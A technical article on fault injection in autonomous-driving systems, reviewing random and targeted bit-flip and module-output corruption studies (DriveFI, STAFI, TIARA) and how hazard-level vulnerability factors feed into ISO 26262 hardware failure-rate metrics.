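*TreeFI* sorts faults rather than scenes. Flipping a particular bit can change one number greatly and another hardly at all, so the method groups the numbers inside a neural network into ranges where the flip has a similar effect. Before any injections, it predicts the risk in each range from the size of the change. For a small image-recognition network, Bires and colleagues needed 34,934 injections to estimate failure rates to within one percentage point at 99% confidence, while an earlier statistical method needed 740,354. The campaign took 28 minutes instead of more than seven hours, and its results were closer to those of an exhaustive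 test. However, a failure in that study meant a change in an image's label, and a margin of one percentage point would be too wide for rare hazards on the road.

The ordinary margin of error is unreliable for a class with only one hazard and is zero for a class with none. For the open road in the example, the 95% upper bound is 4.7 ÷ 10,000, or 0.047%, nearly five times the estimate. *Coverage estimation methods for stratified fault-injection* (Cukier, Powell and Arlat, 1999) describes classical and Bayesian ways of setting confidence limits on stratified results.

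Stratified sampling also depends on knowing the weights. Jonsson and Lelong (2021) point out in *Rare event simulation for electronic circuit design* that it requires good prior knowledge of the space of possible outcomes. If the tightest scenes in the table took up 2% of driving time instead of 1%, with the extra time taken from the open road, the factor would be 0.187% instead of 0.107%. That error is almost four times the calculated margin, and running more simulations would not reduce it. Testers need measurements from real traffic to set the weights.

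## What random injection has found in driving systems

In 2019, Jha and colleagues used DriveFI to inject random faults into two driving systems, NVIDIA's DriveAV and version 3.0 of Baidu's Apollo. Both versions are now old, so we can infer little from the results about cars on sale today. The results are still useful because the researchers traced errors from a flipped bit to the movement of the car.

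DriveAV drove three motorway scenarios and Apollo drove three urban ones, using two cameras and a lidar. At 7.5 scenes a second, a 500-scene DriveAV drive lasted a little over a minute and a 2,400-scene Apollo drive more than five minutes. The car never had to change lanes, and no other vehicle followed it. None of the 50 golden runs in each scenario was hazardous.

The study gives detailed results for one scenario per system. In the typical golden run, the car came no closer to an obstacle than 16 metres with DriveAV and 11.2 metres with Apollo. A fault therefore usually had to reduce that distance by at least ten metres before the run counted as hazardous under the study's 1-metre rule.

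### Random faults in the GPU

The GPU campaign had 2,400 runs, 800 in each of three DriveAV scenarios. Each run had one fault injected into the result of a randomly chosen instruction. At five minutes a run, each scenario took almost three days. Jha and colleagues stopped at 800 runs per scenario because they had seen no hazards and more runs would have taken too long. They could not repeat the campaign on Apollo because Apollo and the injector needed different versions of NVIDIA's driver software.

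Of the 2,400 faults, about 46 (1.9%) silently corrupted a command to the actuators. Another 176 or so (7.35%) crashed the software or made it hang, and 61% of these were crashes. None of the faults caused a hazard, and the car kept much the same distances as in the golden runs.

Given this result, the hazard-level AVF in these scenarios could still be as high as about 0.125%. How often a wrong command leads to a hazard is even less certain, because only 46 runs had one. If 5% of wrong commands led to a hazard, there would be a 9% chance of seeing no hazards in 46 such runs.

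Jha and colleagues also report that 0.02% of the GPU faults made the software misclassify an object, for example by taking a pedestrian for a vehicle. Of these misclassifications, 2% lasted more than one frame, and the longest lasted eight frames, or about a second. None changed an actuator command. The 0.02% can't be a share of runs, because 0.02% of 2,400 runs is less than one. It could be a share of the campaign's 1.2 million scenes, which would mean 240 misclassifications, about five of them lasting more than one frame. But this is a guess, so the 0.02% isn't a sound basis for comparison with other studies.

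Earlier researchers tested object-recognition networks in isolation and found silent corruption rates as high as 20%. The much lower rate in DriveAV suggests that the rest of the driving software removes many of the errors in a network's output, although the networks and injection methods also differed.

CPU faults may be less likely than GPU faults to cause silent errors. In *Exploiting Temporal Data Diversity for Detecting Safety-critical Faults in AV Compute Systems*, Jha, Cui and colleagues injected faults into both the CPU and the GPU while an open-source driving program ran. Every CPU fault either had no effect or caused a crash or hang. This is probably because CPU code handles many memory addresses and branches, where a wrong value tends to stop the program, while the GPU mostly does arithmetic.

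### Corrupting the output of a module

To find out what happens to errors that get past the GPU, Jha and colleagues also used DriveFI to corrupt the outputs of software modules directly, in both DriveAV and Apollo. They injected DriveFI's 41 fixed faults, such as maximum throttle, and ran campaigns with randomly chosen outputs and values. The longer faults lasted 10 to 100 scenes, or 1.3 to 13 seconds.

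No corruption lasting a single scene caused a hazard. Random corruption over 10 to 100 scenes caused none either, but it pushed the car closer to the limits. The table shows the most extreme value in any run of the two scenarios with detailed results.

| System and measure | Golden runs | Random corruption, 10 to 100 scenes | Hazard limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, closest approach to an obstacle | 8.7 m | 8.0 m | 1.0 m |
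| Apollo, furthest from lane centre | 0.34 m | 0.70 m | 0.80 m |
| DriveAV, closest approach to an obstacle | 15.2 m | 12.6 m | 1.0 m |
| DriveAV, furthest from lane centre | 0.024 m | 0.43 m | 0.80 m |

Fixed faults that lasted for many scenes caused a few hazards. In one DriveAV run, false throttle began at scene 400 and continued for 30 scenes, or four seconds, and the car had too little time to stop. In Apollo, 20 scenes of false throttle, or 2.7 seconds, were enough to cause a hazard.

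The length of the fault matters so much because extra speed builds up. Suppose a false throttle command adds 2 m/s² to the acceleration of a car that is travelling at 33.5 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s². After one scene, the car is 0.27 m/s faster, has travelled about two centimetres too far, and needs 1.1 metres more to stop. After 30 scenes without correction, it is 8 m/s faster, has travelled 16 metres too far, and needs 37.5 metres more to stop.

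However, another 30-scene throttle fault in DriveAV did no harm, because the software braked to remove the extra speed. Jha and colleagues measured this correction as the difference between the total brake commands in the faulty run and in a golden run. The difference grew until scene 232 and then levelled off, which means the car had corrected its speed and was braking normally again. A lasting fault is therefore most dangerous when the car has no time to make this correction.

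### Why most faults do no harm

Fresh sensor data limits how long a transient error can last. Errors could last longer in DriveFI's tests than in a production car because the tests ran at only 7.5 scenes a second. At that rate, a wrong command could stay in force for 0.13 seconds, compared with less than 0.02 seconds in a system that recalculates 60 times a second.

Filtering reduces the error further. Suppose the tracking software estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead by giving each new measurement a weight of 20% and its own prediction 80%. The true distance stays at 40 metres, but a fault makes one measurement read 100 metres. The estimate jumps to 52 metres, and each correct measurement then removes a fifth of the remaining error. After ten of them, the estimate is only 1.3 metres too high. If the wrong measurement repeats for ten scenes instead, the estimate reaches about 94 metres,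 and the car may accelerate towards a vehicle only 40 metres away.

Sensor fusion helps when only one sensor's data is wrong, because the software can rely on the others. Jha and colleagues give this as the reason none of the misclassifications in DriveAV reached the actuators.

The controller smooths out sudden changes in the commands, but it can't correct an error that arises after it. *VAP* (Wan, Gan and colleagues, 2024) injected bit flips into Autoware, an open-source driving system, and measured how often an error changed the system's final output. The rate was 20.3% for the program that steers the car along its planned path, 70.8% for the one that then filters the commands, and 80.2% for the last one, which passes them on. Perception programs had much lower rates. In the *FaultGene* tests too, bit flips reduced mission success the most in the control software and the least in perception.

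Random injection seldom hits these vulnerable programs because they run so briefly. In Autoware, each of the three takes less than 0.1 milliseconds per cycle, while object detection in camera images takes 42.2 milliseconds. If faults are equally likely at every moment of computing time, object detection receives more than 400 times as many faults as any one of the three. This may be one reason random injection produces so few wrong commands.

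The last form of masking depends on the surrounding traffic. In one of the Apollo scenarios, all the other vehicles were in a different lane, so false throttle could not push the car into any of them. Designers can't count on this protection because it disappears in heavier traffic.

Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a car in a more demanding situation, crossing a junction without traffic lights while other vehicles crossed its path. They used six methods to alter the data that the perception software sent to the control software, and compared 9,661 altered runs with 8,695 normal ones. Missed objects, blind regions, phantom objects, delays and errors in direction all made collisions significantly more likely.

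Random injection can also find hazardous sensor faults, which often last much longer than a bit flip in a register. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a tool that uses a guided search to find dangerous sensor faults in Apollo. Without the guidance, the tool found far fewer safety violations, but it still found every type of lidar fault that the full version found to cause them. Random injection into driving software finds little when the faults are brief and the car has plenty of room.

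### The module vulnerability factor

With so few hazards to count, Jha and colleagues needed another way to compare software modules. Their module vulnerability factor (MVF) is the share of injected runs in which the car either came closer to an obstacle than in any golden run, or strayed further from the lane centre than in any golden run. The most vulnerable outputs in Apollo were:

| Corrupted output | MVF |
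|---|---|
| Steering angle | 46% |
| Lane classification | 43% |
| Obstacle classification | 10% |
| Throttle | 7% |

DriveAV was also vulnerable to steering and throttle faults, but it handled missing lanes and obstacles better, partly because a separate neural network detects free space on the road.

The two lowest scores, throttle and obstacle, need caution because even fault-free runs can fall outside the golden range. With 50 golden runs, an average of up to about 4% of fault-free runs would do so on at least one of the two measures. The share could be higher for a particular set of 50, which may happen to contain no unusual runs and so give too narrow a range. There is roughly a one in eight chance that at least 7% of fault-free runs would fall outside the range, and a one in thirty chance that at least 10% would. The throttle score could easily be noise. The obstacle score probably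 isn't, and the other two are far too high to explain this way.

The number of injected runs adds more uncertainty. Jha and colleagues repeated each fault 20 to 50 times to collect data for their statistical model. If the MVF comes from samples of that size, a score of 7% represents one to four runs.

The score also depends on how many golden (fault-free) runs the testers carry out. With 500 runs instead of 50, the golden range would be wider, and every module would look safer even though the car had not changed. A fixed boundary would be better, such as the distance the car keeps in 99% of golden runs. Testers could then subtract the 1% of golden runs that cross it.

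Even a precise MVF would not measure danger. In the DriveAV scenario, the car never strayed more than 2.4 centimetres from the lane centre in a golden run, so a run in which it strayed three centimetres would count towards the MVF, although the hazard limit is 80 centimetres. Similarly, Nascimento and colleagues found that a perception error they call linear drift significantly reduced the distance to the nearest vehicle but did not significantly increase the odds of a collision. Conversely, throttle had the lowest of the four scores in Apollo, yet 20 scenes of false throttle were enough to cause a hazard.

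A high MVF is a good reason to examine a module more closely, but it can't replace the hazard-level AVF, and it doesn't measure how often hardware faults corrupt that module's output.

### Networks that drive end to end

DriveAV and Apollo divide driving among many modules. An end-to-end system uses one neural network to turn camera images into a path or a steering command. It may have no object tracker to smooth out a bad measurement and no second sensor to check it against, so we might expect such a system to mask fewer faults.

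The *AVFI* experiments tested a network of this kind, which had learned to drive by imitation and used a single forward-facing camera in the CARLA simulator. When Jha and colleagues damaged the camera images, the car completed fewer trips and its results varied more between tests. Delaying the network's commands also led to more traffic violations. Fresh data normally provides protection, but a delay removes it because every new command is out of date when it arrives. With a two-second delay, a car that has drifted left starts correcting two seconds late, then keeps steering right for two seconds too long. These results were preliminary and include no random bit flips to compare with DriveFI's.

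In *Attacks and Faults Injection in Self-Driving Agents on the Carla Simulator*, Piazzesi, Hong and Ceccarelli (2022) tested another end-to-end network by replacing either a random weight or a random neuron's output with a random number at every step of the drive. They ran each test five times on each of four routes.

| What they replaced | Range of the random number | Trips completed | Trips with a collision |
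|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron | −1,000 to 1,000 | 4 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| One neuron | −10,000 to 10,000 | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| One neuron in every layer | −50 to 50 | 5 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| One neuron in every layer | −100 to 100 | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| One weight | −1,000 to 1,000 | 16 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| One weight | −10,000 to 10,000 | 16 of 20 | 4 of 20 |

In 120 golden (fault-free) runs, the car completed 96 trips (80%) and collided in 19 (16%), and changing a weight made no visible difference to these results. Changing a neuron was disastrous, but the test was very severe. It used a wider range of values than the injection tool's default of −1 to 1, and the fault returned at every step, so the next camera frame could not correct the error. The experiment resembles a permanent defect much more than a single particle strike.

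Later work also suggests that networks tolerate random damage to their weights. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (extended version)* tests openpilot, in which one large network estimates the lanes, the vehicle ahead and the path, and ordinary software then controls the car. With two random bits flipped at a random time, the car had no accidents but followed too closely in 0.5% of runs, compared with none of the fault-free runs. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), flipping 300 random bits in the weights of a network that controls a robot was harmless, although three carefully chosen flips reduced its success rate from 88% to zero.

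This tolerance must come from the network itself, in which most weights contribute very little to the result. Fresh data can't explain it, because a damaged weight affects every frame. The tolerance also depends on the type of flip. The openpilot tests changed only the signs of weights, and the robot's weights were 8-bit integers, where a single flip can change a weight by at most half its range. A flip in the exponent of a floating-point weight can do far more damage.

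*FaultGene* comes closest to comparing the two designs directly, although it tested lost camera frames rather than bit flips. A modular system and an end-to-end network, PilotNet, each drove round a large curve. As the share of lost frames rose from 1% to 10%, the modular system's success rate fell from 100% to 88.75%, and PilotNet's fell from 98.39% to 84.60%. PilotNet's drop was 2.5 points larger, which could easily be chance unless the tests included many hundreds of runs.

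These studies don't establish that end-to-end networks mask fewer faults. The end-to-end systems in the *AVFI*, Piazzesi and PilotNet tests each relied on a single front camera, while DriveAV and Apollo had two cameras and a lidar. Any difference might come from the number of sensors rather than the software design. To separate these effects, testers would have to run both designs with the same sensors, roads and random GPU faults, and judge the runs by the same hazard rule.

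## Finding the rare faults that random injection misses

No single random fault in the DriveFI campaigns caused a hazard. That result limits how high the hazard-level AVF can be but gives designers no dangerous fault to study. Jha and colleagues therefore built a search that predicts which faults are dangerous and simulates only those. Later tools make this prediction from the weights or layers of a neural network. These searches can find many hazards in few runs, but the faults they pick are not typical, so testers must correct the results before using them to estimate the AVF.

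### DriveFI's search

The search uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Each variable has a formula for how likely its values are, given its direct causes. The method, which Jha and colleagues call Bayesian fault injection, has six steps:

1. Run each scenario without faults and record the variables in every scene. They include the tracked objects, the car's speed and position, the planner's raw commands, and the final throttle, brake and steering commands.
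2. Fit the network. Its arrows follow the flow of data through the driving software, and it covers three scenes in a row, with extra arrows from each scene to the next.
3. Pick a scene and a fault, and set one variable to its faulty value, such as maximum throttle.
4. Predict the car's most likely speed, heading and steering angle in the next scene, and calculate its position from the equations of motion.
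5. Calculate the safety potential, which is the room the car has beyond its stopping distance. Keep the fault if the potential was positive before it and is zero or negative after it.
6. Simulate the faults that remain, one at a time.

The training data for step 2 includes runs with random faults, because some variables hardly change in ordinary driving. The model treats each variable as normally distributed, with an average that is a weighted sum of the variable's direct causes.

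In step 3, the search also removes the arrows that lead into the faulty variable. In ordinary driving, high throttle usually means that the road is clear, because the planner accelerates when it has room. A model based only on scenes with high throttle would therefore predict a clear road. Once the arrows are removed, the throttle gives no information about the road. The fault changes only the variables downstream of it, so the pedestrian from the recorded scene is still in front of the car.

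In the earlier motorway example, one scene of false throttle added about 1.1 metres to the stopping distance. The search would keep that fault only if the car had about 1.1 metres or less to spare, which is true of very few scenes.

Because the prediction covers only the next scene, the search can miss a fault whose effect builds up slowly, such as a small steering error that the software carries forward. A weighted sum also can't represent a sudden change of behaviour, such as emergency braking that starts at a certain distance. Step 6 removes false alarms, but it can't recover a dangerous fault that step 5 rejected.

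### What the search found

Jha and colleagues applied the search to the three urban scenarios that Apollo drove. Each scenario has 2,400 scenes, and each scene can have any of DriveFI's 41 fixed faults, which makes 98,400 possible faults per scenario. The search selected 561 faults across the three scenarios, and 460 of them (82%) caused a hazard when simulated. They occurred in 68 of the 7,200 scenes. In 95% of the hazards the car hit a pedestrian, and in the other 5% it left its lane.

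Many of the dangerous scenes occurred just as the software first registered a pedestrian or just as the car began to brake. In the first case, the search selected faults that removed or misclassified the pedestrian, and in the second, faults that made the car accelerate. One scenario also had dangerous scenes in bends with no vehicle ahead. Apollo tends to follow the vehicle in front when lane markings disappear, so losing the markings matters more when there is nothing to follow.

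The throttle command accounted for 24% of the selected faults, the input to the controller for 18%, and the obstacle type after sensor fusion for 15%. The search never used 56% of the fault types. For example, it never corrupted the object type reported by the camera software alone, perhaps because sensor fusion can correct that error.

The other 101 selected faults caused no hazard, perhaps because the safety potential is calculated assuming only comfortable braking. Nobody knows how many dangerous faults the search rejected, because Jha and colleagues simulated only the ones it selected.

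### Checking the speed-up

Jha and colleagues report that the search was 3,690 times faster than testing every fault. Simulating all 98,400 faults at nine minutes each would take 14,760 hours (615 days), while the search took four hours to select which faults to simulate. The reported figure leaves out the time spent simulating the selected faults, which was about another 54 hours. Including it reduces the speed-up to about 250-fold.

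That figure may be too low, because the 615 days are for one scenario, while the 58 hours appear to cover all three. If so, the speed-up is about 760-fold. But these figures exclude the runs that supplied the training data. Repeating each of the 41 faults just 20 times would take about five days, although testers could reuse the fitted model for later searches.

The hit rate is a better measure of what the search adds, since nobody would test every fault. The 460 faults known to cause hazards make up 0.16% of the 295,200 faults in the three lists. A tester drawing from the lists at random would need about 640 runs, or four days, to find one, while the search needed 1.2 runs per hazard.

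The paper also makes a misleading comparison between the 460 hazards and 5,000 random injections, which took several weeks and caused none. If the testers had drawn 5,000 faults at random from the same three lists, they should have found about eight hazards, and the chance of finding none would have been about 1 in 2,400. The random campaigns mostly tested something else. For instance, 2,400 of the injections were bit flips in the GPU while DriveAV drove on motorways, and few of those changed a command, whereas the search tested extreme values in the outputs of Apollo's software as it drove in town.

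The closest match is the campaign that injected the same 41 faults into randomly chosen scenes. Faults lasting one scene caused no hazards there either, but Jha and colleagues don't report how many of those runs used Apollo. If they repeated each fault 20 times in each Apollo scenario, they made 2,460 runs and should have seen about four hazards, with about a 2% chance of seeing none. The two results may therefore not be fully consistent.

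### Choosing influential weights

DriveFI searches over the values that software modules pass to each other. Finding harmful bit flips in a neural network's weights requires a different approach, because a network has millions of weights, most of which barely affect its output.

Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks within Autonomous Vehicle Software*, ranked the weights by a score:

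importance of a weight = (weight × gradient)²

The gradient measures how quickly the network's error changes as the weight changes. Multiplying it by the weight gives a rough estimate of how much the error would change if the weight were zero. This is a first-order Taylor approximation, which gives Taylor-guided fault injection its name. The weight's score is the square of this product, so a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 scores 0.01, while a weight of 0.01 with a gradient of 2 scores 0.0004.

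Schmedding and colleagues calculated the scores from recorded drives, then flipped two bits in one weight before each simulated drive. They tested openpilot and Learning by Cheating (LBC), a research system whose network plans the car's path from a camera image. Both drove on a curved road in cloudy weather.

| Weight with the flipped bits | LBC: runs with a hazard | openpilot: runs with a hazard | openpilot: runs in which it handed control to the driver |
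|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Any weight, at random | 5.9% | 2.6% | 21.4% |
| One of the 500 most important | 12% | 10.8% | 21.0% |
| One of the 50 most important | 14% | 22.7% | 18.3% |

Targeting the top 50 weights made hazards more than twice as common in LBC and almost nine times as common in openpilot. However, random flips were already dangerous, probably in large part because of which bits they hit. If both positions are random, about 6% of double flips include the highest exponent bit, and flipping that bit usually turns a small weight into an enormous one. That 6% is close to LBC's hazard rate of 5.9%. In a separate test on LBC, single flips caused the most hazards in the exponent and the fewest in the fraction bits.

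### Adding the moment of the fault

*Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (extended version)* extends the idea with STAFI, which chooses both which bits to flip and when to flip them. It starts from the 100 most influential weights in openpilot's network and searches for the flips that most change the predicted path. It then injects them at a risky moment, such as when the car is close to a slower vehicle or near the edge of its lane. This represents an accidental fault that happens to hit influential bits at such a moment.

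| Flipped bits | Time of the fault | Runs with too little headway | Runs in which the car left its lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0% | 1% |
| Random | Random | 0.5% | 1% |
| Chosen | Random | 31% | 68% |
| Chosen | Risky moment | 42.25% | 76% |

The test of the full method covered five kinds of fault in four scenarios, with 20 repeats of each, for a total of 400 runs. Random double flips were barely distinguishable from no fault, while the chosen flips made hazards common. Most of the increase came from the choice of bits. The timing probably matters more than the table suggests, because the "random" times all fell when the car was moving fast and getting closer to the vehicle ahead.

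Random flips look much safer in STAFI's tests than in the work of Schmedding and colleagues, even though both studies tested openpilot. STAFI's random tests changed only the signs of weights, while its chosen flips were mostly in exponent and sign bits. The difference in harm between its random and chosen flips is therefore due partly to the search and partly to the greater damage an exponent bit can do.

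The same problem affects the paper's claim that STAFI found 29.56 times more hazards than the best alternative, because all the alternatives flipped only sign bits. The figure is also based on the sum of the headway and lane percentages, which counts a run with both hazards twice.

STAFI still worked on a newer version of openpilot, 0.10.3, which has a redesigned network and stores its weights in 16 bits instead of 32. Bit flips chosen to make the car accelerate led to too little headway in 35% of runs and to lane departures in 50%, while fault-free runs had neither. This test used only two scenarios with 20 repeats each, so both percentages have a margin of error of about 15 points. On the older version, the corresponding rates for the same kind of fault were 60% and 32.5% across all four scenarios. The newer version is still vulnerable to a few targeted bit flips, but it is unclear from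 these results whether it is more or less vulnerable overall.

### Finding the sensitive layers first

In *Early Reliability Assessment of AI-based Automotive Systems*, Hegde, Selvaraj and colleagues (2025) describe TIARA, a method that begins without simulating a drive. They tested it on YOLOP, a network that detects lanes, objects and drivable road. A steering controller used the detected lanes to keep a car centred.

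In the first step, they flipped the most significant bit of each of the network's 7.94 million weights, one at a time, and ran the network on three images per scenario. They measured how far each flip moved the estimate of the lane centre. Faults in layers 15 to 33 did not affect this estimate, mainly because those layers serve other tasks, such as detecting objects. A system that relied on those tasks for emergency braking would need its own analysis.

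The second step was to simulate a 23-second drive with each of the 1,000 faults that had the largest effects in each scenario. The nine scenarios were a straight road, a winding road and a road where another vehicle changes lanes, each in daylight, at night and in rain.

Even these faults moved the car out of its lane in only two daylight runs, three night runs and up to nine runs in rain. Hegde and colleagues put the rate of critical failures at 0.2% to 0.9%, which matches those counts divided by 1,000. But each condition had 3,000 runs, so if the counts cover all of them, the rate was about 0.07% to 0.3%. The car was travelling at 12 kilometres per hour, which gave the controller plenty of time to correct a bad estimate. Hegde and colleagues expect more failures at higher speeds.

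Simulating a drive for every weight in all nine scenarios would have taken at least 264,000 hours, or about 30 years on one computer. TIARA took about 6,650 hours of computing, up to 43.2 times less. The first step took nearly all of that time, and testers could speed it up by flipping only a sample of the weights.

The saving over random sampling is much smaller. For three daylight scenarios, simulating a random sample of faults took 56.4 hours, while TIARA took 33.2 hours because it skipped faults in the harmless layers. The 33.2 hours appear to leave out the first step, which took about 735 hours of single-core time per scenario. If so, random sampling would take much less computing time for a single estimate. TIARA makes more sense when engineers also want to know which layers are sensitive, or can reuse the first step for many later tests.

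Hegde and colleagues also checked ten faults on real hardware, with the network on an NVIDIA Jetson computer and the controller on a separate real-time machine. The road, car and camera were still simulated. The five high-impact faults caused two lane changes both in the original simulation and on the hardware, and the five low-impact faults caused none in either. This is evidence that the simulation correctly shows what happens after a weight changes. The testers still injected the faults through software, so the experiment doesn't show whether real particle strikes would change the weights in that way.

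### From a hit rate to a vulnerability factor

When 82% of the faults a search chooses lead to a hazard, that percentage mainly measures how good the search is at finding hazards. It is not the vulnerability factor, because a better search would have a higher hit rate on the same car.

Almost all the risk in openpilot's network comes from weights outside the 50 most important, because there are so many of them. The network has about 5.8 million weights, so if flips are equally likely in all of them, only one flip in 116,000 lands in the top 50. Flips in those 50 led to a hazard 22.7% of the time, so they add about 0.0002 percentage points to the factor. The factor for random double flips was about 2.6%, so the top 50 account for roughly one hazard in 13,000.

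To recover the factor from a targeted campaign, testers can use importance sampling. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, gives the general method, which applied to a car becomes:

hazard-level AVF ≈ (1 ÷ *n*) × sum over all runs *i* of h(*i*) × p(*i*) ÷ q(*i*)

Here *n* is the number of runs, and h(*i*) is 1 if run *i* ended in a hazard and 0 if it didn't. The natural probability p(*i*) is the chance that a fault arising in the real car would be the one tested in run *i*. The selection probability q(*i*) is the chance that the testers' procedure picks that fault on a given draw. If the testers pick a fault 100 times more often than it arises naturally, each hazard it causes counts as one hundredth of a hazard. Stratified sampling applies the same correction to whole classes of scene.

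Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100,000 equally likely faults and a search flags 500 of them as dangerous. For each of 2,000 runs, the testers toss a coin, then draw a fault from the flagged list on heads or from the full list on tails. No hazards occur without a fault.

| | Flagged faults | All other faults |
|---|---|---|
| Natural probability of each fault | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Selection probability of each fault | 0.001005 | 0.000005 |
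| Weight of each run | 0.00995 | 2 |
| Runs | 1,005 | 995 |
| Hazards | 824 | 1 |
| Contribution to the factor | 0.41% | 0.10% |

The factor is 0.51%, although 41% of the runs ended in a hazard. The single hazard among the unflagged faults counts as much as about 200 hazards among the flagged ones. It is also the main source of uncertainty, because with one hazard in 995 runs, the unflagged faults could contribute as much as 0.47% to the factor.

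This works even if the search's predictions are inaccurate. Tyagi and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate a network's accuracy after a fault in the chip that runs it. Calculating this exactly for MobileNet, a common network, would have taken 111 years. They sampled each fault in proportion to its natural probability times a rough guess at the resulting accuracy, based on which bit flipped. A bad guess makes the estimate converge more slowly but doesn't bias the result. *ISimDL* (2023) uses the same principle to concentrate fault injections where their effects on a neural network would be more noticeable.

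Poorly chosen selection probabilities can still make a campaign almost useless. Owen estimates the probability that a software project with ten tasks, each of random length, takes more than 70 days. When the simulation made every task four times longer on average, 10,000 weighted runs were equivalent to only about five ordinary ones, and a single run had 43% of the total weight. Lengthening only the four tasks that determined the finishing date worked far better. For a car, targeting the few conditions that cause hazards is likewise a more reliable way to sample than making everything about the drive more extreme.

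### Faults the search can never choose

The correction works only if every fault that can cause a hazard has some chance of being selected. If q is zero for a dangerous fault, that fault never appears in the campaign, so weighting cannot account for it. The estimate is then too low, and there is no way to detect the error from the results.

DriveFI simulates only the faults that pass its model's filter, and STAFI flips bits only in the 100 weights it starts from. STAFI chose the bits using recorded data, so its 400 runs may have tested as few as five pairs of flips, one for each kind of fault. If all 53 billion possible double flips were equally likely, those five pairs would add only about one ten-billionth to the factor, even if they always caused a hazard. There are surely other dangerous pairs, but we can't tell how many from this campaign.

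A search can also become too narrow if it focuses on the kinds of cases it has already found. Owen describes a search for cases in which the larger of two random numbers exceeded a high limit. Either number could exceed it, but the search concentrated on one and underestimated the probability by about half. A search for driving hazards could make the same mistake if it found many dangerous faults near pedestrians and stopped testing faults on bends in the road.

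The remedy is to draw some of the faults from their natural distribution, as the coin toss does in the example. This gives every fault a chance of being selected and limits the weights. No run can have a weight above 2 if half the draws are natural, or above 10 if a tenth are.

Testers can also check a sample of the faults a search rejected. Hegde and colleagues did this with 200 faults that had a small effect in the first step and 200 that had none, and both groups produced similarly mild movements of the car. This is good evidence that the first step works, but the samples were small. Even if none of the 200 low-impact faults caused a hazard, the hazard rate among all such faults could still be as high as 1.5%, which is higher than the rate among the faults TIARA selected.

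For DriveFI, the 460 known hazards mean that at least 0.16% of the faults in the three lists are dangerous. Simulating 3,000 randomly chosen rejected faults would take about 19 days on one simulator. If testers did this and saw no hazards, up to 0.1% of the rejected faults, or about 295, could still be dangerous. Between 0.16% and 0.26% of all faults in the three lists would then be dangerous.

That range would still not be a hazard-level AVF for the car's hardware, because it treats all 41 faults as equally likely in every scene. Testers can't calculate the weights because nobody has measured how often a particle strike sets the throttle to its maximum or makes a pedestrian disappear from the software's list of objects. The DriveFI paper proposes injecting random hardware faults in the critical scenes, which avoids this problem because the weights then depend only on how common each kind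 of scene is on the road.

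## Turning the factor into a failure rate for a safety standard

A hazard-level AVF is a probability per fault, so it doesn't show on its own whether a car is safe enough. Engineers also need to know how often faults arise and what rate of dangerous failures is acceptable. ISO 26262 sets the limits on that rate for electronics in road vehicles.

### What ISO 26262 asks of hardware

A company that follows the standard first works out which malfunctions could cause harm and sets a safety goal for each, such as preventing unintended steering. It then rates each hazard by severity, exposure and controllability. Exposure is how likely the car is to be in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous, and controllability is how easily the people involved could avoid harm. The ratings determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, with D the strictest.

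Shastry (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment in Autonomous Vehicles*, notes that the standard assumes a driver who can step in. For a car without one, a company could rate every hazard as uncontrollable, but Shastry warns that this may make the car too expensive. He proposes rating the car's own ability to reduce the risk instead. Unless the standard changes, ASIL D is a sensible assumption for a computer that steers and brakes by itself.

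The numerical targets apply to random hardware faults, such as bit flips and worn-out transistors. The standard distinguishes several kinds:

| Kind of fault | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Single-point | Violates a safety goal by itself, in a part with no safety mechanism |
| Residual | Violates a safety goal because the part's safety mechanism doesn't cover it |
| Latent | Stays hidden, and does harm only in combination with another fault |
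| Safe | Can't contribute significantly to violating a safety goal |

The single-point fault metric (SPFM) is the share of all faults that are neither single-point nor residual:

SPFM = 1 − (single-point rate + residual rate) ÷ total fault rate

The latent fault metric (LFM) is the share of the remaining faults that don't stay hidden. The third measure is an overall rate, the probabilistic metric for random hardware failures (PMHF). Infineon gives it as:

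PMHF = single-point rate + residual rate + ½ × latent fault rate of the safety mechanism × fault rate of the part it protects × lifetime

The last term covers cases where the safety mechanism has already failed when the part it protects fails. If both fail, either is equally likely to fail first, so the term includes a factor of one half. For transient faults, Efody leaves out this term, and the latent-fault metric doesn't apply.

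*Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* (In Compliance, 2016) analyzes an electric power-steering system. In the chip that drives the motor, faults that could turn the wheels unintentionally occur at a rate of 28 FIT (failures per billion hours). A check on the motor current catches 90% of these faults and cuts the power, so the residual rate is 2.8 FIT. The other 25.2 FIT are dangerous only if the check has also failed.

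Rajaram, in *Understanding Functional Safety FIT Base Failure Rate Estimates*, a Texas Instruments paper, lists the targets:

| Level | SPFM | LFM | PMHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIL B | at least 90% | at least 60% | at most 100 FIT |
| ASIL C | at least 97% | at least 80% | at most 100 FIT |
| ASIL D | at least 99% | at least 90% | at most 10 FIT |

Sources disagree about ASIL A. In Compliance gives no required rate, while Texas Instruments (2023) lists 1,000 FIT.

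A design has to meet both the percentages and the rate. A computer with 5,000 FIT of faults and an SPFM of 99% still has 50 FIT of dangerous faults, five times the ASIL D limit. An unprotected part with 5 FIT of faults, all dangerous, meets that limit but has an SPFM of zero.

At 10 FIT, a million cars that each run for 500 hours a year would together violate the safety goal about five times a year. This allowance covers the whole system that performs the function, including sensors and actuators, so the computer can use only part of it.

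### Where the vulnerability factor enters

*ISO 26262 Fault Analysis in Safety Mechanisms* names the quantities that engineers use to get from a part's fault rate to these metrics. The residual rate is a product of four terms:

residual rate = base fault rate × (1 − safe share) × share of the rest that could violate the safety goal × (1 − coverage)

Coverage is the share of dangerous faults that the safety mechanism catches. The two middle terms together act as a vulnerability factor, where the outcome is a violation of the safety goal.

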